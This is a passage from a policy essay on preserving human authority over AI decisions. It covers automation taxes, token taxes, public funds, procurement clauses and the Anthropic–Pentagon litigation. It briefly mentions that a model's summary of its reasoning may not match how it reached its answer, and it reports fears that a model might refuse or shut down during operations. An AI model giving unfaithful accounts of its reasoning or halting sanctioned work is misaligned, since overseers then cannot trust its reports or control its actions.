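Risk is also harder to insure when many companies use the same model. Suppose that 1,000 companies each have a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, and more than 20 in fewer than one year out of 500. If the companies all use the same model and the losses come from a defect that affects them all, the insurer might pay nothing for decades and then owe $1 billion at once. The average yearly loss is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital. Zucca argues that this kind of defect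 prevents insurers from pooling the risk and makes the developer's incentives decisive, although developers now bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause.

### Harm that nobody can claim for

Courts and insurers both need someone who has suffered a loss, a way to value it and a defendant who caused it. When people lose decision-making authority, all three are often missing. If every bank dismisses its loan officers, the country loses people who know how to judge a borrower, but no applicant can show how much they lost as a result or which bank was responsible. In the earlier example of 20 companies, each handover cost every company 1 a year. No company would sue over a loss that small, especially if it had to sue 19 others and was causing them the same loss.

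Liability and insurance can make organisations pay for bad decisions, but they give them no financial reason to have people make the good ones. This gap widens as AI systems become more accurate. A benefits agency whose software never made a mistake would owe no compensation and would be offered an insurer's lowest premium, even if its officials had lost all real authority over who gets paid.

Legislators can partly avoid the need to prove a loss by setting a fixed sum for each breach of a duty, as California did with the $500 penalty in SB 947. Someone still has to discover the breach. A fixed sum also covers only decisions that affect an identifiable person, so it does not apply when a parliament passes laws its members no longer understand.

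## Using taxes, ownership and public revenue

A government can use taxes to change what it costs to replace people with AI, even when the harm is spread too thinly for anyone to prove a loss in court. Most governments already influence this cost, largely unintentionally, because they tax wages more heavily than software.

### How US tax law treats workers and software

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates effective tax rates, the share of income from work or investment that goes to tax after deductions. In the 2010s the rate on labour was about 25.5%, or 33.5% counting the benefits people lose when they take a job. The rate on software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. About half of the decline came from rules that let companies deduct the cost of machines sooner.

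This difference can make automation profitable even when it wastes resources. Suppose a task costs an employer $100 if a person does it, including $25.50 in tax, and $90 if software does it, including $4 in tax. The employer saves $10 by automating. But the software uses $86 of resources to do work that a person would have done for $74.50, and the government loses $21.50 in revenue.

Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. At those rates, a special tax on automation would be unnecessary. If Congress left existing rates alone, an automation tax of about 10% would raise employment by 1.14%. Firms would then automate a task only if that cut its cost by more than 10%. The tax would affect only borderline tasks, where replacing the worker adds little to productivity, whereas a general tax on capital would also discourage firms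 from buying better machines for work that machines should clearly do.

A 2025 tax act lowered the tax rates on investment again. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates that the rate on off-the-shelf software bought by corporations fell from 20.2% to 1.8%, and the rate on equipment from 10.8% to 3.3%. These figures use a different method and do not continue the earlier series. The act permanently allows companies to deduct the full cost of such purchases in the first year, whereas the old allowance had shrunk to 40% and would have ended in 2027. Company spending on training already faced a rate of only 1.9%, so the act removed an advantage that training had over software. The Congressional Research Service expects total investment to rise by only about 1.4%.

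A company that rents AI by subscription can deduct the fee immediately, as it does wages, but it pays no payroll tax on the fee.

Critics argue against taxing machines more. ITIF's *How MIT's Work of the Future Project Gets It Wrong* (2020) argues that doing so would significantly reduce wage growth. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that Acemoglu and colleagues overlook what people do after a machine replaces them. A supermarket that installs self-checkout machines, for example, frees its cashiers for other work. The strength of this objection depends on whether those cashiers find work that is about as productive and well paid.

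### Why firms may automate too much

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that firms can automate so much that they reduce their own profits. A firm that replaces a worker saves a wage, but the worker then has less to spend. Rivals bear part of the resulting loss in sales, so each firm weighs the whole saving against only its own share of the loss. The incentives resemble those in the table of two firms that both drop human review, except that here firms are harmed because their customers have less income.

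Their model has N identical firms that sell to the same customers. A person costs w per task, and AI costs c (which in the review-cost model stood for the cost of review). Workers spend a share λ of their income on the firms' products, and new jobs or benefits replace a share η of the wages that workers lose. Each automated task therefore reduces spending on the firms' products by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

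Firms automate the easiest tasks first. Fitting AI into the next task costs k × α, where α is the share of tasks already automated. A firm acting alone counts only its own part of the lost sales, ℓ/N, and stops at

α = (w − c − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms decided together, they would count all the lost sales and stop at

α = (w − c − ℓ)/k

When both results lie between 0 and 1, the difference between them is the amount of over-automation:

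ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

One of the paper's illustrations, scaled to a wage of $100 per task, has seven firms, AI that costs $30 per task, and k equal to $100. Workers spend half their income on the firms' products and recover 30% of lost wages, so each automated task costs the seven firms a total of $35 in sales. The firm that automates the task bears $5 of that loss. Each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although all seven would earn more if they stopped at 35%.

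When all firms automate 65% of their tasks, automation adds about $1.60 to each firm's profit per original task, compared with about $6.10 when they all stop at 35%. Workers' income per original task, including what they recover, is $54.50 at 65% and $75.50 at 35%. But a firm that stopped at 35% while its rivals continued to 65% would earn $4.50 less per task than if it had matched them. Even a firm that foresees the outcome therefore has no reason to hold back alone.

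Competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would automate 35% because it bears the whole loss of sales, while firms with very many rivals would automate 70%.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six remedies. The table applies each to the example.

| Remedy | Result in the example | Does it end over-automation? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining that raises the share of wages recovered from 30% to 65% | Over-automation falls from 30 percentage points to 15 | Only if workers recover all their lost pay |
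| Universal basic income | Firms still automate 65% | No |
| Tax on profits | Firms still automate 65% | No |
| Giving workers all the profits | Firms automate 61% | No |
| Agreement among six of the seven firms | Six automate 40% and the other 65% | No, and each member gains by leaving |
| Tax of $30 per automated task | Firms automate 35% | Yes |

A basic income adds to a firm's sales whether or not the firm automates. A profit tax takes the same fraction of profit either way, so the most profitable choice stays the same. The automation tax works because it charges each firm for the $30 of sales that its rivals lose when it automates. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, and the tax could fall as more workers recovered their pay. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and a subsidy would be the right correction.

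These results come from a model with one sector, one period and no foreign competition, in which wages are fixed and owners spend nothing on the firms' products. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions, they find that falling wages and spending by owners shrink the gap but do not normally close it, while AI that produces more per task than a person widens it. They describe the result as a vulnerability because layoffs have not yet been large enough for its effect on profits to show.

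The basic model also measures losses incompletely. Its firms produce the same amount however much they automate, so weaker demand only lowers prices. The calculated loss counts profits and wages in dollars but omits what buyers gain from those lower prices. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a similar omission in the case where AI raises output.

Other assumptions can reverse the conclusion. In the model in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026), the effect of automation depends on how productive AI is, how easily workers can retrain and who owns the profits. Under stress-test assumptions, automation cuts household consumption to less than half of what it would otherwise be. Under more favourable assumptions, it raises consumption by 18%. Bayraktar places the present US economy near the boundary between the two cases, but that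 estimate relies partly on assumed inputs. A subsidy for keeping employees can discourage the last step of automation in this model as much as a tax does, although it costs the government money.

### Robot taxes and token taxes

"Robot tax" is a loose name for several proposals, including a levy on companies that automate and dismiss staff, a ban on deducting the cost of automation, and a higher corporation tax. A levy triggered by layoffs would miss a new company that never hired anyone. Under a ban on deductions, inspectors would have to decide whether a piece of software replaces employees or helps them. Corporation tax is easier to collect, but a multinational can move its software and patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and record its profits there. In the layoff model, taxing profits also leaves the incentive to automate unchanged.

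*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on AI use. AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. A 10% token tax would add ten cents to each dollar of the bill. The tax would be due in the customer's country, so an AI company could not avoid it by moving its profits or data centres. Countries without AI companies of their own would also receive revenue.

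An AI company could still report fewer tokens to the tax authority than it charged customers for. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because many models write long passages of reasoning that customers never see. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud companies running the models check the count. If that failed, the tax authority would charge an average amount for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect how the model produced its output. They acknowledge that the first two methods are unsolved research problems. A company could also avoid the tax entirely by running an openly available model on its own computers, so they suggest research into a registry of advanced chips.

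A token tax might do little to keep people in work, even with perfect enforcement. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment in AI, so someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe would pay the tax but an insurer that uses AI to refuse claims would not.

Taxing business use might not change much either. Suppose $500 of tokens can replace an employee who costs $50,000 a year. A 10% token tax adds $50, while labour taxes at 25.5% come to $12,750. The token tax would have to be 2,550% to match the labour taxes, and higher if tokens became cheaper.

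Any tax on AI also prevents some useful work. If a service costs $1 and a customer values it at $1.05, a 10% tax stops the sale. The customer loses a benefit worth five cents, and the government collects nothing. A lost sale can do much more harm when the service is a more accurate medical diagnosis.

### Charging for decisions that nobody reviews

A tax that keeps people employed does not necessarily keep them in charge. naviHealth employed nurses and therapists, but it set them a target that rewarded following the software's forecast. Similarly, a company could owe no automation tax if it kept its staff to gather documents and carry out instructions while software made the decisions. The same tax would fall heavily on a farmer who used robots for all the physical work but still decided what to plant.

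The automation tax in the layoff model also allows more automation as AI gets cheaper. If AI cost nothing in the example above, firms would automate 95% of tasks without the tax and 65% with it. The tax would still correct over-automation as the model defines it, but people would do 35% of the tasks, down from 65% when AI cost $30.

A charge on consequential decisions that nobody reviews would serve the purpose more directly. If the tax authority counted decisions, a company could combine 1,000 refusals into one "batch decision", so the charge should be based on the number of people affected. The law should also list the decisions it covers, such as dismissals, benefit cuts and refusals of medical care, because companies would otherwise define "consequential" narrowly.

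The hardest thing to measure is whether anyone really reviewed the decision. The authority could use seeded-error tests and set the charge per decision at

t × (1 − d + s)

where t is the full charge, d is the detection rate and s is the share of right answers that reviewers overturn. Reviewers who approve everything have d = 0 and s = 0, so their employer pays the full charge. The employer also pays the full charge if they reject half of all cases at random, because d and s are then both 0.5. Only reviewers who can tell right answers from wrong ones reduce the bill.

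In the review-cost model, review costs the insurer $10 a claim and catches half of the errors. If reviewers overturn no right answers, review also halves the charge, t. When the system is wrong 2% of the time, catching errors saves another $2 a claim, so review saves the insurer money overall if t is above $16. That threshold rises to $19 at a 0.5% error rate and $20 with a perfect system. A charge slightly above $20 would therefore keep review worthwhile however accurate the system became.

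That is useful only if society wants a person to decide for reasons other than accuracy. Reviewers who overturned 1% of correct answers would barely change the charge but would make a very accurate system less accurate. For decisions where accuracy matters most, such as diagnosis, a legislature could instead charge a yearly fee for each system and waive it if people demonstrably set the criteria, heard appeals and could switch the system off.

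None of this would have much effect on a government department, which would be paying the charge to its own treasury.

### Governments that no longer need taxpayers

Governments have financial reasons to look after the people who pay taxes. Suppose a government spends $1,000 on training that raises someone's pay by $300 a year. At a tax rate of 25.5%, it collects an extra $76.50 a year and recovers its money in about 13 years. If competition from AI shrinks the raise to $50 a year, recovering the money takes about 78 years. Voters may still want the training, but the treasury no longer gains from it.

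Kulveit and colleagues compare a future in which governments rely on taxes from AI companies to rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue. Rentier states need little tax from their citizens, so citizens have less influence over them, and their governments can use the revenue to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. Governments that relied on taxes from AI companies might treat their citizens in a similar way.

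In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross examined 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ross proposed three explanations: low taxes and generous spending weaken demands for accountability, oil money pays for repression, and oil wealth can grow without the education and skilled work that help people organise. All three could apply to AI revenue, and AI might also make repression cheaper.

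Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) challenged this finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* Countries with oil may be undemocratic for reasons that existed before the oil was found. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, with some records going back to 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as it relied more on natural resources. They found no such pattern, and many of their tests suggested that resources had helped democracy.

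Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that foreign companies took much of the profit from oil until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. They found that oil did hinder democracy after that change. A meta-analysis by Anar Ahmadov (2014) found a negative association between oil and democracy overall, though it differed between regions. In a 2015 review, Ross concluded that oil tends to keep authoritarian governments in power longer.

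The evidence that oil protects autocrats is therefore stronger than the evidence that it destroys established democracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If Andersen and Ross are right about nationalisation, the effect of AI revenue will also depend on who receives it. A state that taxed AI heavily would be more like an oil state than one that left the profits with private companies, but leaving the profits with those companies would give them much of the power. Whoever receives the revenue, Norway's example is a reason to strengthen courts, elections and parliaments before it arrives.

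*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, extends the comparison from governments to all powerful organisations. Companies pay people because they need their work, and governments educate them partly because educated people produce more. Once AI can do the work, neither companies nor governments get a return on this spending. Drago's original essay, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, predicts that they will then stop paying for education, salaries and support for the unemployed. Drago and Laine add that people without wealth would lose the chance to rise by working, so whoever held power at the time might keep it.

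However, elected leaders would still need votes even if they no longer needed workers. Drago and Laine would have to show that leaders could ignore, manipulate or abolish elections, and oil states offer only partial evidence for that. Oil never replaced the soldiers and clerks whom governments need to carry out their orders. If AI replaced them, citizens would have less power than in any oil state, so oil states are a poor guide to how bad the outcome could be.

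*The Intelligence Curse* recommends developing technology that keeps people economically relevant. This would preserve the incentives that Drago and Laine want to protect, but only while people with AI do better work than AI alone. After that, people would need another source of income and influence.

Taxing automation could give governments a reason to want more automation. In one of Bayraktar's experiments, doubling the tax rate from 0.10 to 0.20 raises revenue from 0.039 to 0.057 units of output. At a rate of 0.589, firms stop automating and the revenue disappears. A treasury that relied on the money would oppose a tax high enough to keep the work with people. One solution is to spend the revenue on temporary programs, such as retraining, and pay for schools and courts from other taxes.

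### Dividends, public funds and shares

| Remedy | Who controls the income | Who votes on company decisions | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen dividend | The legislature | Existing shareholders | The government cuts it when people depend on it |
| Public wealth fund | The government and the fund's managers | The fund's managers | Managers vote for whatever earns most |
| Shares in each citizen's name | Each citizen | Each citizen, or a broker acting for them | Poorer people sell, and few of the rest vote |

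Kulveit and colleagues warn that state support gives a government leverage over people, and this concern applies most directly to dividends. People who live on payments from the state have less to withhold from it than taxpayers, who can demand a say in return for their taxes.

A government can easily cut such payments, as happened in Alaska. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money, and each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature had to approve the dividend each year, like other spending. In 2018 voters elected a governor who had campaigned for full dividends. Alaskans could respond to the cut because they could vote, and their right to vote did not come from the dividend.

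A constitutional right to a fixed share of the fund's income would be harder to cut, though it would still give people only money. They could influence companies by choosing what to buy, but would have no say in how an insurer judged claims or an employer dismissed staff.

Public wealth funds can provide that influence if their shares carry votes. Norway's oil fund owns on average about 1.5% of the world's listed companies and votes at their shareholder meetings. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar fund for AI. Companies that received major public research grants, computing power or contracts would give the fund 1% to 5% of their shares. The fund would also receive part of a levy on the value that AI and robots add, and would pay for citizen dividends, insurance for displaced workers, education and public services. Another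 part of the levy would fund cuts to payroll taxes, which would narrow the tax gap between employing people and using software.

The design is untested, and the levy would be hard to calculate. If a doctor and an AI system are both necessary for a diagnosis, removing either loses all the value, so each could be credited with 100% of it. The Shapley value, one method that Syed and colleagues suggest, averages what each adds over every order in which they could join. It would give the doctor and the system half the value each, even if the doctor only signed the result. A company could therefore reduce the levy by making a signature a compulsory step.

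A fund can also shift power from companies to the state. If ministers choose the managers, the fund's votes give the government influence over companies as well as over the people who receive dividends. Citizens could elect the managers instead, but a citizen who owns a tiny fraction of a fund has almost no reason to study how it votes, so real authority would probably remain with the managers, or with whatever software they used to decide.

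Giving shares directly to citizens avoids both the yearly vote on payments and the powerful fund. To take the income back, the state would have to confiscate property, which is harder than cutting a budget. Keeping ownership broad is difficult, though. In the 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small group gained control of much of the economy. A ban on selling would prevent this, but people then couldn't use their shares to pay for an emergency.

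Wider ownership may also do little for the poorest households. When Bayraktar raised the share of automation profits going to domestic households from zero to 60% in a model, total consumption rose by only about 1.5%. The model distributes those profits in proportion to existing wealth, so households with few assets receive little and would gain more from equal shares.

Voting rights could change decisions even when the dividends were small. Suppose a public fund owns 5% of the insurer in the review-cost model, and its citizens are also the insurer's customers. At a 2% error rate, dropping review earns the insurer $8 a claim. The citizens receive 40 cents of that but suffer $30 of harm. A fund that represented them fully would vote to keep review, although it would need other shareholders' support to win. If the system never made a mistake, dropping review would earn the citizens 50 cents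 a claim and cause no such harm, so the fund would vote to drop it. To protect human authority in that case, the law that created the fund would have to instruct its managers to vote to have people set the criteria and hear appeals, even when this lowered the dividend.

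## Using procurement rules

A government can influence a company without owning shares in it, because it is often a large customer. If an agency buys only systems that its officials can question, override and stop, suppliers have to offer such systems to win the contract. The agency can usually set this requirement without a new law.

### When buyers have power over suppliers

Suppose a pause-and-override function costs $2 million to build, and a supplier keeps 15% of its revenue as profit. A $20 million contract brings in $3 million in profit, so the supplier will build the function to win it. A city with a $1 million contract offers only $150,000 in profit, and the supplier will turn it down. Fourteen such cities could together offer $2.1 million if they all asked for the same function, so small buyers gain from shared contract terms.

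Once the function exists, the supplier may include it for other customers, because maintaining two versions costs more than maintaining one. Something similar happened with airbags. In the mid-1980s the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags. Few cars had them at the time, and Ford later offered them to the public. The order was only part of the reason, because a federal rule on crash protection was pushing carmakers in the same direction. Human control is harder to spread than airbags, because an override button does nothing unless the customer employs people with time to use it.

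Buyers lose bargaining power once they depend on a supplier. If switching would cost an agency $4 million, the supplier can ignore any requirement worth less than that to the agency. Requirements for human control therefore belong in the first contract, while rivals are still bidding.

Some buyers don't want more control. An agency that hopes to cut staff benefits from rubber-stamping, just as an insurer does, and it will not enforce a clause that makes that harder. Someone outside the agency, such as a public auditor, then has to check compliance.

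### Writing the contract

Before a benefits agency invites bids for software that recommends which payments to stop, it should decide which actions the software may take without a caseworker's approval. For example, it might let the software restore payments but not cut them. The agency should also count the errors its caseworkers make now and find out what causes them. If most wrong cuts happen because letters go to old addresses, correcting the addresses may be cheaper than buying AI.

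GSA's draft contract clause of March 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, shows some of the technical requirements a buyer can set. It would require a system that reasons in steps or searches for information to summarise those steps, record which model handled the request and why, and link to the sources it used. A model can write a plausible summary that does not match how it reached its answer, so the agency should also keep the input, the model's version, its original recommendation and the official's decision. The contract should let a named official pause the system without asking the supplier. An override should take effect at once, and the software should not repeat the rejected recommendation unless the facts change.

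Bidders should then state how many reviewers their design needs. If the software makes 10,000 recommendations a month and a careful review takes 12 minutes, the agency needs 2,000 hours of review a month, or about 17 people reviewing for 120 hours each. A bid that budgets for three reviewers leaves them about two minutes per case. It will look much cheaper, and the agency should reject it or add the missing salaries to its price.

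The agency should run a seeded-error test with its own officials before it accepts the system. GSA's draft lets the government run automated tests on the live system at any time, but these measure the software's bias, truthfulness and safety, not whether officials notice its mistakes. A supplier may object that it isn't responsible for inattentive officials. The agency can separate the effect of inattention from that of the supplier's screens by having some officials work from the original case files and others from the screens. If officials catch 70% of the planted errors with the files and 40% with the screens, the supplier has to improve the screens.

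If the software is more accurate than the officials, the agency can instead test whether they can change the criteria, decide an appeal, and run the service for a week with the software off.

The agency might hold back a fifth of the price until the system passes its tests, and repeat them each year before paying the next instalment. It should not pay per case closed, which rewards speed, or per payment stopped.

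Finally, the agency must be able to leave its supplier. GSA's March draft requires suppliers to provide tools for exporting all government data in open formats, complete enough to rebuild the records in another system. It also requires suppliers to make a reasonable effort to give officials 30 days with a major new model before withdrawing the old one. The June revision would bar suppliers from charging extra in ways that seriously hinder an export. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, objected to this in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026), arguing that suppliers should not have to absorb the cost of non-standard exports. An agency can avoid this dispute by having bidders price the export in advance, while they are still competing for the contract. The agency must also keep enough experienced caseworkers to use the exported data.

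### How payment terms can defeat human review

Medicare's WISeR model (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) shows why payment matters. It began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run for six years. Technology companies use AI to help check whether traditional Medicare should cover certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. A licensed clinician must review a request before a company recommends refusing it. But the companies earn a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for quality measures.

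Suppose a company earns 15% of the cost of each treatment it refuses, so refusing a $6,000 treatment earns it $900. If its software recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are mistaken, careful review at $50 a case costs $50,000. If clinicians catch half of the mistakes, the company also loses $45,000 in revenue. It would therefore make about $95,000 more if clinicians signed every refusal without careful review.

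Medicare can audit refusals and penalise bad ones. If audits catch one wrongful refusal in 20, the penalty has to exceed $18,000 to outweigh the $900. Doctors can also resubmit a request or appeal. If half of the wrongful refusals are reversed and the company loses its share of those, the penalty needed falls to $9,000. Quality adjustments could reduce it further if they measure wrongful refusals and not just how fast the company answers.

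A more accurate system would make fewer mistakes, but the company would still earn $900 from each mistake that was not overturned. The payment also rewards the company for setting the software to recommend more refusals. naviHealth's targets put similar pressure on individual employees, but here the pressure comes from the buyer's contract.

A flat fee for each request would remove the company's reward for refusing, but also its reason to look for wasteful treatment, which costs taxpayers money and can injure patients. Medicare could add a bonus based on how many planted errors the clinicians catch, including both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals.

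### European model clauses and US memoranda

Most agencies can start from existing terms when they write their own. In March 2025 a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated model contractual clauses for AI, with a full version for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk and a light version for others. A month later the US Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda to federal agencies, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it.

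| | EU model clauses | US memoranda |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow them | Nobody, unless a buyer puts them in a contract | Federal agencies, except for national security systems |
| When the strictest terms apply | The AI Act classes the system as high-risk | The system's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects |
| Who has the main duty on human oversight | The supplier, which must design the system so that people can oversee it | The agency, which must train operators and arrange oversight |
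| How a buyer can avoid the duty | By leaving out or editing the clauses | By having its chief AI officer waive a requirement in writing |

The European clauses turn much of the AI Act into contractual obligations to the buyer. The supplier must keep logs and documentation, and must help the public body explain decisions to the people they affect. The clauses leave payment, acceptance and liability to the rest of the contract, so a public body could attach the full version of the clauses to a contract that pays the supplier for every refusal.

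M-25-21 requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, and offer people human review or an appeal where appropriate. Like Canada's directive, it can cover a system even if a person oversees the decision. M-25-22 directs agencies to guard against dependence on one supplier, for example through rights to move their data and models. Neither the memoranda nor the European clauses require a buyer to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

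Agencies had until April 2026 to apply M-25-21's practices to high-impact systems or stop using those systems. They disclose their progress through compliance plans and yearly inventories of how they use AI. The December 2024 inventory, compiled under an earlier version of the policy, listed more than 1,700 uses, including 227 that could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had obtained extra time to comply for most of these. The plans and inventories mainly report whether an agency has a procedure, such as a test or an appeal process. They do not show how often officials changed a system's output or whether those changes were right.

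### The General Services Administration's clause

GSA's clause 552.239-7001 would add some of these requirements to contracts across the federal government. The March draft required suppliers to provide "a means for the Government to implement human oversight" but did not require officials to use it.

The same draft gave the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". If a supplier's policy required a person to approve certain decisions, its software could not have refused to proceed without that approval. The draft added that the rule did not oblige anyone to retrain a model. *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) points out that contractors may therefore be unable to comply, since many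 restrictions are part of the model itself.

GSA published a revision on 17 June that covers only large language models that process government data and exempts those inside common products such as word processors. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), the requirements on human oversight remain. The licence now extends only to the work defined in each contract. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that the government would have to give the supplier written notice and a chance to fix problems before terminating a contract for political bias and charging the supplier for removing the system.

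Law firms disagree about whether the ban on refusals survived. Jenner & Block reports that it is gone, while Ramsden and Loring say it remains, as do Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. Jenner & Block is probably right, because Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) lists the rights the new licence gives the government and does not include the ban, which was on that list in March. In addition, a sentence about retraining that Ramsden and Loring quote matches the March text.

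Many of industry's objections concern intellectual property and cost, but some are directly relevant to human control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement says that most contractors build on someone else's model and cannot make its developer disclose intermediate steps or give notice of changes, because developers sell on standard terms and refuse to negotiate. The Coalition suggests that GSA itself negotiate with the leading AI companies and publish a list of those that accept its terms. This would use the government's buying power where it is greatest, but it would also favour companies large enough to get on the list.

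The Coalition also found a conflict between privacy and oversight. The June text requires controls that stop contractors' staff from viewing government data during normal operations, and it defines that data to include whatever the model produces. Under a literal reading, a contractor hired to check a model's answers could breach the clause by reading them. GSA could fix this by limiting the ban to technicians who run the system behind the scenes, as the Coalition proposes.

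Trade associations also object to secret tests. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small technology companies, objects that the government need not reveal how it tests for political bias until it moves to end a contract. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wants the government to use widely available tests instead. Suppliers can train a model to pass a test they have seen, so the government has good reason to keep the questions secret. It could still publish the criteria, as the smaller companies ask. Contractors did welcome some of the changes. The PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, praised the narrower licence.

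The clause was still a draft when comments closed on 3 August. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) describes the June notice as a way to gather opinions before any further step, which could be formal rulemaking or a quicker departure from existing rules.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The argument over suppliers' restrictions had already reached the courts. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, US defence and intelligence agencies started using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations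 but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

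Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising the government, that it had denied the company a fair process, and that the designation violated the law it relied on, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. The government had conceded that Anthropic had no secret access to Claude once the Pentagon installed it, and that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. A few days before calling the company a threat, Hegseth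 had proposed treating it as essential to national security. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to buy from whomever it liked.

The other case concerned a designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. In April, the appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to suspend the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September, it upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent it from doing national security work, as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for Pentagon work.

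The two rulings are compatible because they apply different laws. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the DC Circuit case covers manipulation by "any person", whatever the motive. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that training a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and a news report in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

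The judges also emphasised different facts. Lin found that Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were only contractual, and that the company could neither monitor nor enforce them through the software. The majority in Washington looked at what Anthropic could train Claude to refuse. Both can be right, since a company may be unable to interfere with a model it has delivered but still able to change the next version.

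On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the litigation was continuing in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

### Whether the government or the supplier should decide

The argument for the government is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If suppliers could choose which lawful operations to support, a few companies' terms of service would shape military policy. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates when the military depends on the product. The majority in Washington worried that overly constrained models might shut down during an operation, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A supplier could also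 use its veto for worse purposes than Anthropic's, such as demanding a higher price or helping a politician it favoured.

One argument for the supplier is that Anthropic has tested how Claude fails, so a buyer that overrules its warnings about those failures may kill the wrong people. Companies are also normally free to refuse to sell a product for a purpose they think is wrong. When AI replaces soldiers who could refuse an order, a supplier's restrictions could make up a little for that loss, but only while rival suppliers impose them too. Hegseth's remark about other suppliers suggests that they would not.

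Anthropic's case for restricting autonomous weapons rested largely on AI's unreliability, so it would weaken if Claude became more accurate than soldiers, leaving accountability as the main reason for human control. Its case for restricting mass surveillance would grow stronger as AI improved, because a more capable system could learn more about more people.

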